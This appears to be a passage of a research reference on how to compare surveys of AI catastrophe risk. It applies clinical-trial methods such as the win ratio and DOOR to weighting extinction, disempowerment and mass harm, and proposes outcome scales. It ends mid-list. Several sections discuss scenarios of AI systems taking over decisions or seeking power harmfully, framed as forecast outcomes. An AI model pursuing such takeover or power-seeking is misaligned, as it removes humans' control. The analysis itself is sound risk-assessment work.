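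### Ranking patients instead of weighting events

Trialists seldom weight composites because they struggle to agree on the weights, as Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024) explain in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*. The win ratio, which Stuart Pocock and three colleagues introduced in 2012, needs only an order of importance. Researchers compare every treated patient with every control patient. In each pair, the one who lives longer wins. If both survive, the one who stays out of hospital longer wins, and if neither goes into hospital, they tie. Here are the results for five invented patients, whom researchers followed for a year:

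| | Control 1: dies in month 8 | Control 2: in hospital in month 6 | Control 3: no events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated 1: in hospital in month 3 | win | loss | loss |
| Treated 2: no events | win | win | tie |

The treated patients win three pairs and lose two, so the win ratio is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. An analysis of each patient's first event would have counted the hospital stay in month 3 as worse than the death in month 8, because the stay came sooner.

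The main criticism of this method is that no number of lesser events can outweigh a more important one. In Reed and Gouda's example, a patient who has one heart attack loses to a patient who needs repeated procedures for chest pain, no matter how many procedures that patient needs.

A minor outcome can still produce most of the wins if patients tie on all the more severe ones. The TRILUMINATE trial tested a repair for leaking heart valves and reported a win ratio of 1.48. The treated group's wins exceeded its losses by 0.8% of all pairs on death or valve surgery, and by 14.4% on quality of life. On hospital admissions, it had more losses than wins. The patients knew which treatment they had received, which may have affected how they rated their health. The ratio also leaves out ties. In the EMPEROR-Preserved trial of a heart failure drug, the win ratio was 1.25, but most pairs tied, and wins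 exceeded losses by only 1.9% of all pairs. Pocock and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the difference between wins and losses beside the ratio.

The desirability of outcome ranking, or DOOR, puts each patient in one overall category before making any comparisons. The five patients above would fall into three categories: alive with no events, alive after a hospital stay, and dead. The two who went into hospital now tie, so the treated patients have three wins, one loss and two ties. Each tie counts as half a win:

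(3 + ½ × 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 67%

Desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR) estimates the probability that a treated patient does better than a control patient. It can put a patient with several lesser events in a worse category than a patient with one, but the ranks don't show how far apart the categories are. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* (Hamasaki, He and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding this information through "partial credit". Patients with no events score 100, those who die score 0, and doctors or patients choose the scores in between.

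These scores can change which treatment looks better. In the DORI-05 trial of two antibiotics, 70.3% of patients on doripenem had no bad events, compared with 67.6% on levofloxacin. But 4.8% of the doripenem group had at least two bad events or died, compared with 2.7% of the levofloxacin group. The estimated probability of a better outcome on doripenem was 51%. Doripenem leads by 0.7 points if one bad event scores 50 and two score 25, but levofloxacin leads by the same small margin if they score 90 and 50. Hamasaki and colleagues suggest mapping the "tipping boundary" where the preferred treatment changes.

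### The expected severity of a forecast

Weights work in the same way for forecasts of AI catastrophe. The forecaster first lists outcomes of which no two can both happen, for instance by classifying each future by the worst thing in it. A future in which AI takes control and later kills everyone then counts only as extinction. The expected severity is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its weight:

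expected severity = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ

*Weighted analysis of composite endpoints with simultaneous inference for flexible weight constraints* (Nguyen Duc and Wolbers, 2016) compares treatments using the same kind of weighted sum. If each weight is the cost of an event, the difference between two treatments' sums is the expected difference in cost.

Consider two invented forecasts that both give a 10% chance of some catastrophe:

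| | Recoverable mass harm | Disempowerment | Extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Forecast B | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% |

Let extinction have a weight of 1, recoverable mass harm 0.1 and disempowerment d. In percentage points,

A: 9d + 1

B: 6 × 0.1 + 4 = 4.6

The scores are equal when d is 0.4. Someone who thinks disempowerment is half as bad as extinction will consider A worse (5.5 versus 4.6), while someone who thinks it is a quarter as bad will consider B worse (4.6 versus 3.25).

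A ranking, by contrast, makes the two forecasts look almost equally bad, although B gives extinction four times the probability. Suppose we draw one future at random from each forecast and see which is worse, with extinction ranked worst and recoverable harm mildest. A's future is worse in 9.6% of draws and B's in 9.4%, and the rest are ties. The ranking leaves out how much worse extinction is, which is what many people would most want to know.

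Researchers can also calculate expected severity for a survey's respondents as a group. If the same weights are used for every respondent, putting the mean probabilities into the formula gives the mean of the individual scores. This doesn't hold for medians, so a survey that publishes only medians allows a rough calculation at best.

### A comparison that needs no weights

Sometimes one forecast is worse whatever the exact weights are. To check, we can add up the probabilities from the worst outcome downwards. If one forecast gives at least as much probability to every level of "this bad or worse", it has at least as high an expected severity under any weights that respect the order. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Take a forecast C of 7% mass harm, 2% disempowerment and 1% extinction, and a forecast D of 1%, 3% and 6%:

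| | C | D | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| Disempowerment or worse | 3% | 9% | 10% | 4% |
| Any of the three | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

D is at least as high as C in every row, so D is worse. A and B can't be ranked this way, because B is higher for extinction and A is higher for disempowerment or worse.

The test works because we can rewrite expected severity in terms of these levels. With weights w₁ for mass harm, w₂ for disempowerment and w₃ for extinction, it equals

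w₁ × P(any) + (w₂ − w₁) × P(disempowerment or worse) + (w₃ − w₂) × P(extinction)

If the weights respect the order, each difference in brackets is zero or more, so raising the probability of any level can never lower the total. In a clinical trial, the probabilities are estimates from a sample, so an apparent dominance could be due to chance. Nguyen Duc and Wolbers therefore calculate confidence intervals that hold simultaneously for all weights that respect a chosen order.

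The XPT provides real forecasts to test. Its AI experts had higher medians than its superforecasters for both AI catastrophe and extinction by 2100, so their forecast is worse, however much worse than a catastrophe someone considers extinction to be. But the superforecasters' own forecasts for AI and nuclear weapons fail the test, because nuclear weapons had the higher median for catastrophe (4% against 2.13%) and AI had the higher one for extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Let c be the weight of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction. Subtracting the extinction medians from the catastrophe medians gives, roughly,

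nuclear weapons: 3.93c + 0.07

AI: 1.75c + 0.38

On these numbers, AI and nuclear war are equally dangerous when c is about 0.14, which means extinction is about seven times as bad as a lesser catastrophe. AI is the greater danger if that ratio is higher, and nuclear war is if it is lower.

The test still requires people to agree on the order of severity, and some won't. Many heart patients would rather die than have a disabling stroke, and a person could likewise think permanent disempowerment under a cruel regime is worse than extinction. That person would still find D worse than C, because D gives more probability to both outcomes. Someone who considers a comfortable loss of control milder than the death of a tenth of humanity can't rely on the test and would have to use weights. That person would find C worse only if recoverable mass harm were more than about 83% as bad as extinction.

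### The price of a life in survey thresholds

The price per death implied by survey thresholds ranges from $100,000 in the MIT rubric to $2 billion in LEAP. For comparison, governments decide how much to spend on safety using the value of a statistical life, which US government departments put at about $13 million. At that value, it is worth spending up to $130 on each of 100,000 people to prevent one expected death among them.

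| Threshold | Value of the deaths at $13 million each | Damage threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP: 50 deaths | $650 million | $100 billion |
| MIT rubric: 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | $100 billion |
| Automated AI Risk Outlook: 100,000 deaths | $1.3 trillion | $220 billion |

In the LEAP bundle, the death threshold is worth about 1/150 of the damage threshold, while in the MIT bundle it is worth 130 times the damage threshold. Both would need a death threshold of about 7,700 to match $100 billion in damage. The thresholds in the Forecasting Research Institute's newer dashboard differ in value by a factor of only about six.

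Policymakers can misread these probabilities if they assume a higher minimum severity than the survey used. LEAP's 62% is the chance of an event that could be as small as one plane crash, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of a $100 billion disaster. In the MIT study, a reader who takes "catastrophic" to mean at least a million deaths will overestimate the minimum severity by a factor of more than a hundred.

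The official value of a statistical life is a guide to small risks, and poorer countries use lower figures. Applying it to everyone alive would put the cost of human extinction at about $100,000 trillion, nearly a thousand times the world's annual economic output. Nobody could pay that amount, and it leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

### How much worse is extinction?

How heavily to weight extinction depends mostly on whether future people count. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He argued that the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents all the generations that might have followed.

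If we measure harm by deaths among people alive today, a recoverable disaster that kills a tenth of them is a tenth as bad as extinction, which gives the weight of 0.1 in the example above. If we also count a trillion future people (an invented number) whose lives extinction would prevent, the disaster's weight falls below 0.001.

Counting future generations tends instead to raise the weight of disempowerment. Someone who cares only about present people might give a comfortable life under AI control a weight near 0, so that forecast A scores 1 and forecast B scores 4.6. For someone who cares about the long-term future, permanently losing most of its value is almost as bad as extinction. The permanent dictatorship in the discussion of lost potential kept 5 of the 100 units of value that humanity could have expected, which gives a d of 0.95. A then scores about 9.6 and B about 4, so these two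 people could disagree about which forecast is worse even if they agreed about every probability.

Economists usually also discount the future, giving later welfare less weight than welfare today. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a planner who must decide whether to accept a risk of extinction in return for much faster economic growth under AI control. With no discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, and no finite gain can make up for losing it. With a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare a century from now counts about 5% as much as welfare today. In one of their central cases, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over.

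The planner is much less willing to risk immediate extinction. In the same case, where AI raises growth to 30% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%. (The paper's text has 0.0028%, but its table gives the probability as 0.0028.) The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner represent this with a risk-aversion parameter, set to 1.5 in this case. With a value of 1, the acceptable risk rises to 45%.

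The acceptable risk also depends on how good life is now. The model treats life at a bare subsistence level as no better than death, and its published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With the parameter at 1.5, they would already have 99.5% of the welfare that any amount of wealth could provide, so growth could add almost nothing. If people consumed 50 times the subsistence level, which seems more realistic, the formula would give an acceptable risk of about 9%. The conclusion that even a very small risk justifies giving up the growth therefore depends partly on a questionable figure for current consumption.

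Some people object that no single scale can measure all these losses. Suppose someone cannot say whether permanent rule by a benevolent AI is worse than a pandemic that kills a billion people. If the two were equally bad, a pandemic that killed one person fewer would be better than the AI's rule. But the person may still be unable to choose, which suggests that the original options weren't equal and that no exact value of d represents their view.

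This is a good objection to demanding one correct weight, but people can still use a range of weights. Someone who finds any d between 0.5 and 0.9 reasonable can conclude that forecast A is worse than B, because every value in that range is above 0.4. Someone whose range runs from 0.2 to 0.6 cannot rank the two forecasts, because that range includes values on both sides of 0.4.

Others hold that extinction is so much worse than anything else that no amount of another harm could outweigh it. This view ranks outcomes the way the win ratio does and has the same weakness. It implies that a forecast with a 1.01% chance of extinction and no other danger is worse than one with a 1% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of permanent dictatorship, which few people would accept after comparing them.

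### Equal p(doom), different welfare

A person's p(doom) contains no information about what they expect if doom is avoided. Growiec and Prettner show why this matters by dividing p(doom) into four steps. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. Let p₂ be the probability that it then takes over the main decisions, and p₃ the probability that an AI that takes over has goals that conflict with human welfare. Even if its goals are good at first, they may go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct, which has probability p₄. Then

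p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner invented sets of these probabilities to match well-known estimates, and warn readers not to attribute them to the people who gave those estimates. Multiplying out three of the sets gives these futures:

| Scenario | No transformative AI | AI without a takeover | Takeover that goes well | Doom at once | Doom later | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
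| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 9% | 10.5% | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 8% | 7.2% | 15% |

The first two scenarios have nearly the same p(doom). In the first, the economy has a 50% chance of growing much as it does today, while in the second AI always arrives and usually speeds up growth without taking control. More of the doom in the second scenario also comes later, so a planner who discounts the future would give it less weight. Expected severity would not reflect the difference in growth, because every future without a catastrophe scores zero.

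Growiec and Prettner use "doom" for extinction or permanent disempowerment, but their welfare calculations treat both as extinction, which amounts to setting d at 1. They also count a takeover by a well-meaning AI as the best possible result, even though they expect any takeover to be irreversible. In their third scenario, humans permanently lose control of the main decisions with 80% probability, and most of those futures go well. Their p(doom) for that scenario is 15%, but it would be 80% if every permanent loss of control counted as doom.

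## Which comparisons between surveys are valid?

Saeri and colleagues open their study of 24 AI risks by noting that forecasters in the XPT put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%. That was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so comparing only the 3% with another survey's result leaves out the larger and much less worried group.

The outcome an estimate refers to can also change when the estimate is cited. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) first describes the "concerned" group's 25% in the adversarial collaboration as a chance of existential catastrophe, and a few pages later as a chance of extinction. The second description is too narrow, because the collaboration's definition also included an unrecoverable collapse that left people alive.

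Four steps catch most of these errors:

1. Write out both outcomes in full, including what AI must do to cause them.
2. Check whether one outcome contains the other.
3. Put both forecasts on the same horizon and under the same condition, as far as possible.
4. Compare who answered and in what format, and check whether each published number is a median, a mean or a share of respondents.

Two survey results are comparable if their outcomes, time horizons and conditions match so closely that any gap must come from the respondents, the survey format or the passage of time. If one outcome includes the other, we can only say which result should be higher, namely the one for the broader outcome. We learn little if it is higher, because people with identical beliefs could have produced that gap. If the narrower outcome has the higher number, the two groups must differ in their beliefs or in how they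 answered. Results that fit neither description are not comparable.

### From components to composites

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a permanent AI takeover and a 10% chance to AI killing a tenth of humanity. That person's probability for "either" must lie between 20% and 30%. It is 20% if the mass deaths could only happen as part of a takeover, and 30% if the two could never happen together. In general,

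max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The cap of 1 matters when the components are likely. Two components of 60% and 70% put the composite somewhere between 70% and 100%.

These limits apply to one coherent person, and medians don't respect all of them. The table shows three invented respondents:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 10% | 0% | 10% |
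| Second respondent | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Third respondent | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.3% |

The component medians add up to 2%, but the composite's median is 10%. If the third respondent had given 10% to each component, the medians would have added up to 20% and the composite's median would still have been 10%. When the components can't happen together, their means always add up to the composite's mean.

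Hadshar lists the XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from hazards that humans don't cause. These add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% that the superforecasters gave for extinction from any cause. Some of the difference may come from causes that aren't on the list, and some may be an artefact of adding medians. We can't tell how much comes from each without the individual forecasts.

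If everyone in a sample gives the broader outcome at least as high a probability as the narrower one, the mean and median for the narrower outcome are still lower limits on those for the broader one. This holds for the median because at least half the sample gave the narrower outcome its median or more, and those same people gave the broader outcome at least as much.

A person who answers coherently can't give a narrower outcome a higher probability than a broader one that includes it, but this rule doesn't apply to medians from different samples. That is how ESPAI's question about control could have a higher median than its broader question without any respondent being incoherent.

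### Changing the date or the condition

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers about ten years, while many surveys ask about 2100. If the risk were exactly 10% per decade and stayed constant, the chance of extinction over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

This assumes that each decade carries the same risk for people who survive to its start. Few people who worry about AI think so. Someone might believe that humanity will build superintelligence within ten years, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone in that time and a 90% chance that it is safe for good. That person's probability of catastrophe is 10% both for the next ten years and for the period to 2100. Surviving a decade with superintelligence should also lower people's estimates for the next decade, because it would be evidence that the danger was smaller than they feared.

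Forecasts don't follow the formula either. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 1% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. At constant risk, that would become about 15% by 2100, but the expert median was 10%. The XPT's superforecasters gave the same outcome a 0.01% chance by 2030. At constant risk, that would become about 0.1% by 2100, but their median was 2.13%, more than 20 times as high. Presumably they expected dangerous AI to arrive later.

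Without more information, we can safely conclude only that a later deadline doesn't lower the probability. Hubinger must give more than 10% to extinction by 2100, but we can't tell from his statement how much more.

Conditions need similar care. If A is the catastrophe and H the assumption, then

P(A) = P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H)

Converting a conditional forecast to an unconditional one requires two more numbers, the probability of the assumption and the risk if the assumption is false. If we know only the first, we can calculate a minimum, because P(A) can't be less than P(A | H) × P(H), where A is the catastrophe and H is the assumption.

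Even that first number can be hard to find. LEAP's 23% for rapid progress is the experts' forecast of what share of the panel would later judge that scenario closest to reality, not the probability of the scenario itself. An expert who is sure that progress will fall between the slow and rapid scenarios might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, so using the 23% as a weight gives only a rough conversion. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute changed its write-up after criticism of this point.

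### Verdicts on some common comparisons

| Pair | Verdict |
|---|---|
| ESPAI in 2022 and in 2023 | comparable |
| ESPAI's 5% and the XPT's extinction forecasts | ordered only |
| The MIT study's 21.5% and the XPT and LEAP forecasts of mass death by 2030 | ordered only, approximately |
| The AI safety leaders' 25% and ESPAI's 5% | ordered only, approximately |
| Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Dario Amodei's 25% | ordered only |
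| Expert medians and percentages from opinion polls | not comparable |

Grace and colleagues asked two of their questions about extinction or disempowerment in the same words in the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys. Neither mean changed by much more than a percentage point. Only 149 and 162 people answered these questions in 2022, so each change has a standard error of about two points, which is larger than the change. The 2023 survey drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but this doesn't seem to have affected opinions much.

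On the question that divided 100% among five outcomes, the share of respondents who put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, too big a drop to be chance. This question therefore supports the claim that researchers became less worried, but the other two do not. In the same period, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but this did not make them more pessimistic as a group.

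**ESPAI and the XPT.** The XPT's outcome, extinction by 2100, is a special case of ESPAI's, which also includes disempowerment and has either no deadline or one about 23 years later. The XPT's outcome therefore can't be more likely than ESPAI's. The XPT experts' 3% is below ESPAI's 5%, so the two groups could agree completely. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is consistent with ESPAI's 5% if they think disempowerment is more than ten times as likely as extinction, but we can't tell from the XPT's questions about AI whether they do.

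Hadshar also lists the XPT's results alongside estimates from individuals, with the individuals' definitions in footnotes. One is Toby Ord's 10% estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120. Existential catastrophe is strictly broader than extinction, as Hadshar says, but Ord's estimate covers only catastrophes from unaligned AI, whereas the XPT would also count extinction that people cause by misusing AI. Each estimate therefore covers events that the other excludes, so the two aren't comparable.

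The same goes for Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% by 2070, which Hadshar lists beside the XPT's forecasts of mass death. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of four steps:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% ≈ 14%

In the last step, AI systems seek power in harmful ways, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage. They could cause that much damage without killing anyone, and a terrorist could use an obedient AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

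The MIT study's 21.5% is the mean probability that AI's dangerous capabilities cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes extra measures. An AI disaster that killed 800 million people would pass the study's threshold of a million deaths, so the outcomes are nearly nested, but not completely, because an expert might have put that disaster under one of the other 23 risks.

The 21.5% estimate is about 20 times LEAP's 1% for mass death by 2030 under rapid progress, 60 times the XPT experts' 0.35% and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Sampling error explains almost none of these gaps, since the estimate's 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4%. The lower threshold must account for much of the difference, along with the choice of experts and the use of means. Saeri and colleagues say their estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but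 acknowledge that comparing them with forecasting tournaments is difficult.

LEAP's smaller event, 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, differs from the MIT definition, so similar probabilities for the two are not evidence of agreement. LEAP's median forecasts imply a probability of about 16% by 2031, close to the MIT study's 21.5%, but a plane crash could count only in LEAP and the collapse of democracy only in the MIT study.

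**AI safety leaders and ESPAI.** The leaders' question is broader than ESPAI's because it covers milder disempowerment and any cause. If we ignore the slightly earlier deadline in the leaders' question, any outcome that counts for ESPAI also counts for the leaders' question. As expected, the broader question received the higher probability.

Wording alone probably doesn't explain a fivefold gap. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher numbers, and the leaders work on those risks professionally. The gap is smaller when comparing means, where the leaders' 34% is about 2.4 times the 14.4% for ESPAI's 100-year version.

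We can't tell from the published numbers whether Hubinger or Amodei is more worried. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction within a decade, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which includes extinction on any reading. Hubinger must therefore give Amodei's outcome more than 10%, and could give it 90%. Amodei could put extinction within a decade at anything from 0% to 25%.

**Experts and opinion polls.** *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* contains two figures of 70% that measure different things. One is the audience's median probability of extinction or disempowerment after the talk at Harvard, taken as the midpoint of the 60–80% answer. The other is the share of American voters in a 2023 national poll who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A voter could agree with that goal while thinking extinction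 has a 1% chance.

The share of respondents who agree can be compared across surveys if the question is the same. The organisers of the Harvard talk used the national poll's wording, and 93% of their audience agreed before the talk, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The gap shows that people who attend a talk on AI extinction are unusual, even at Harvard.

The organisers' before-and-after comparison is even stronger, because the same 89 people answered the same question in the same format before and after the talk. Of these, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The talk is the most likely cause, although some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

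Experts and the public can also be compared directly when both give probabilities for the same event, as they did for LEAP's smaller harm.

### How much can the definition matter by itself?

LEAP provides the best estimate, because the same panel forecast a small disaster and an enormous one in the same survey, with the same deadline of 2050. The median expert gave 62% to the small one. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the medians were 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress:

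62 ÷ 5 ≈ 12

62 ÷ 1 = 62

So changing the definition changes the answer by a factor of roughly 12 to 60. This range is flawed because only the forecasts of mass death assume a pace of progress. Without that assumption, the panel's median for mass death was 2%, which gives a factor of 31. That is the fairest single figure, though a ratio of medians may differ from the ratio in any one expert's answers.

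In the XPT, AI experts' and superforecasters' probabilities differed by a factor of about six for mass death by 2100 and eight for extinction. Comparing answers to questions that define catastrophe differently could produce a gap several times as large, even if the respondents held the same views.

The effect of the definition also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for mass death from AI was 100 times their median for extinction by 2030, 24 times by 2050 and about six times by 2100. A correction factor calculated for one of these dates would therefore be badly wrong for another.

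These figures suggest that different definitions of catastrophe could explain most of the gap between the MIT study and LEAP. For 2030, the MIT study's 21.5% is about 70 times LEAP's unconditional 0.3% for mass death. Even within LEAP, the 16% for the smaller event by 2031 is about 50 times the 0.3%. This isn't an exact test, because the smaller event has a much lower death threshold than the MIT study, but there is little reason to conclude that the MIT study's experts consider mass death far more likely than LEAP's do.

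### Are the numbers too unreliable to compare?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of AI existential risk have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but nothing like AI extinction has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI and society. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 12%, at least 100 times the probability given by a superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

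A good track record doesn't help much, they argue, because it can't show who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would give a one-in-a-million risk a probability 10,000 times too high. Yet the 1% minimum affects only about one forecast in 100, and each error barely changes the score under the usual scoring rules. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, we would need around a hundred million forecasts with logarithmic scoring, or a trillion with the Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast).

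Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the XPT's numbers mostly reflect how much different groups worry about AI. Karger and colleagues, who organised the tournament, found some support for this. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where forecasts could soon be checked against events. These believers also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

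*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that even rough probabilities are better than words such as "negligible", which people interpret very differently. It also argues that changes in a forecast over time are useful. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. While news outlets were publishing contradictory predictions, the forecast rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, before Russia invaded on 24 February.

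That example works because the question stayed the same and soon had an answer. Surveys can also keep asking the same question about AI extinction, but we can't soon check the forecasts. They could show that a group has become more worried, but not whether the increase was justified.

The reply also imagines a person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate, so these beliefs are incoherent. Writing them as numbers makes the mistake visible, which counts in the reply's favour even if the example wasn't meant to show this.

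Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using an estimate such as 3% in a cost-benefit calculation is strong, but their arguments are weaker against comparing surveys. Even if the numbers only measure worry, we need matching definitions to tell whether two groups are worried about the same thing. Against comparing ratios within one panel, the strength of their arguments is in between. A forecaster who never goes below 1%, and whose real probabilities are 5% and 0.01%, would report 5% and 1%, which shrinks a 500-fold difference to a fivefold one but preserves the order. Rankings therefore have some value when logic alone doesn't guarantee them, such as the superforecasters' opposite rankings of AI and nuclear weapons for mass death and for extinction.

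Lohn also treats uncertainty by asking how much of an estimate is ignorance. One expert might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. Another might have evidence for only 0.1% certainty of catastrophe and 0.3% certainty of safety, with the remaining 99.6% being ignorance. Both could reasonably state a probability of 25%, since a quarter of the second expert's evidence points to catastrophe. The two answers would count as comparable under all four steps, but new evidence should change the second expert's estimate much more than the first's.

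## What outcome categories should future surveys use?

Between 1997 and 2011, 103 trials on preventing premature birth used 72 different primary outcomes, according to *In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators*. This made the trials hard to combine, much as differing definitions of catastrophe make AI surveys hard to compare. Medical researchers have since tried to agree on which outcomes every trial should report and how to define each one.

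### How trialists agreed on outcomes

A core outcome set is a short list of outcomes that every trial of a particular condition should report, as a minimum. The COMET Initiative began in 2010 to encourage researchers to develop these sets, with patients' help, and to use them (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2015, *The core outcome measures in effectiveness trials (COMET) initiative*).

Many researchers don't use the core outcome set for their field, which is an agreed minimum list of outcomes for every trial to measure. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, looked at 337 publications describing such sets and found that uptake had been checked for only 17 sets. The share of trials that measured the full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. The arthritis set has seven outcomes, plus one for trials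 longer than a year. No trial measured all 19 outcomes in a set for chronic pain. In the one study that asked trialists directly, most of those who hadn't measured the full set didn't know about it. Regulators may have increased uptake of the arthritis set. *Assessing the impact of a research funder’s recommendation* notes that use of the set rose after the American and European drug agencies endorsed it in the 1990s.

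High uptake doesn't prove that a core outcome set changed anything. *Analysis of core outcome set reporting in coronary intervention trials* (2024) found that 55% of trials reported every outcome in a set for heart trials once it was available, but 40% of earlier trials had also done so, and the difference could be due to chance.

The Academic Research Consortium, a collaboration between American and European research organisations, worked on definitions instead, meeting with the FDA and stent manufacturers in 2006 to agree on what counts as a heart attack, a repeat procedure or a clot in a stent. *Clinical end points in coronary stent trials* (2007) acknowledges that such criteria include "certain arbitrary features", but argues that consistency between studies makes them worthwhile. All ten stent trials compared in *Short versus prolonged dual antiplatelet therapy (DAPT) duration after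 coronary stent implantation* used the consortium's definition of a stent clot, but only five used its definition of a heart attack.

AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute could make most of the major surveys of AI catastrophe probability comparable by agreeing on one list of outcome categories.

### What existing scales of AI harm can supply

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives a useful rule about cause. It counts a harm as an AI harm only if it would not have happened without the AI system's behaviour. The rule excludes a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes. It includes the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, killed by a self-driving Uber that had struggled to recognise her as a pedestrian.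 The rule also covers harm that people deliberately use AI to cause.

CSET's staff agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened. Their framework left severity for later work.

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) added a severity scale for ten kinds of harm so that a language model could rate reports in the AI Incident Database. Spot checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and more often for harms without a numerical threshold. Mylius doesn't claim that the same level is equally bad for different kinds of harm. The MIT rubric builds on this scale, but experts using it are instructed to choose the highest level that any harm reaches, which makes sense only if each level is about equally bad for every kind of harm.

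Scales for incidents also miss harm that builds up slowly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* covers 13 kinds of harm but rates one incident at a time, so it doesn't capture harms such as widespread job losses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a severity scale to ten incidents and found a related problem. Sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots each reached level 3 of 5 for several kinds of harm but never level 4 for any, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe.

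Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility separately from severity. They ask whether people can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society. These four questions could have different answers in an AI catastrophe, since engineers might shut down a hostile system years before anyone rebuilt a democracy.

### A proposal: three scales and eight outcomes

The scheme that follows is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. It first describes a future on three separate scales:

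| Level | Deaths caused by AI in any five years | Human control | Welfare and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 1 million | No large loss | As good as today, or better |
| 1 | From 1 million to 10% of humanity | Some countries lose control to AI or to rulers nobody can remove | Much worse for at least a billion people |
| 2 | More than 10% of humanity | Human rulers whom nobody can remove govern at least 90% of people | The typical person rates their life below 4 out of 10 |
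| 3 | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI systems hold power worldwide, and no humans can overrule them | As in level 2, and most people also have no legal rights |

Respondents mark each level above 0 with R if they expect humanity to reverse the loss within 100 years, and N if they don't. For deaths, reversal means the population grows back. A comfortable life under permanent AI rule would be scored as deaths 0, control 3N, welfare 0. A plague from which the world recovers might be scored as deaths 2R, control 0, welfare 1R. As in Mylius's scale, equal numbers in different columns don't mean equally bad losses.

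The scales have 64 combinations even without the marks, far too many for anyone to give each a probability. A survey therefore also needs a short list of outcomes that can't overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses four: recoverable disruption or catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment and extinction. But policymakers would also want to know whether humans or AI systems hold the power, and whether mass death comes with it. A first attempt might have six outcomes:

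- no catastrophe
- mass death with recovery
- lasting human tyranny
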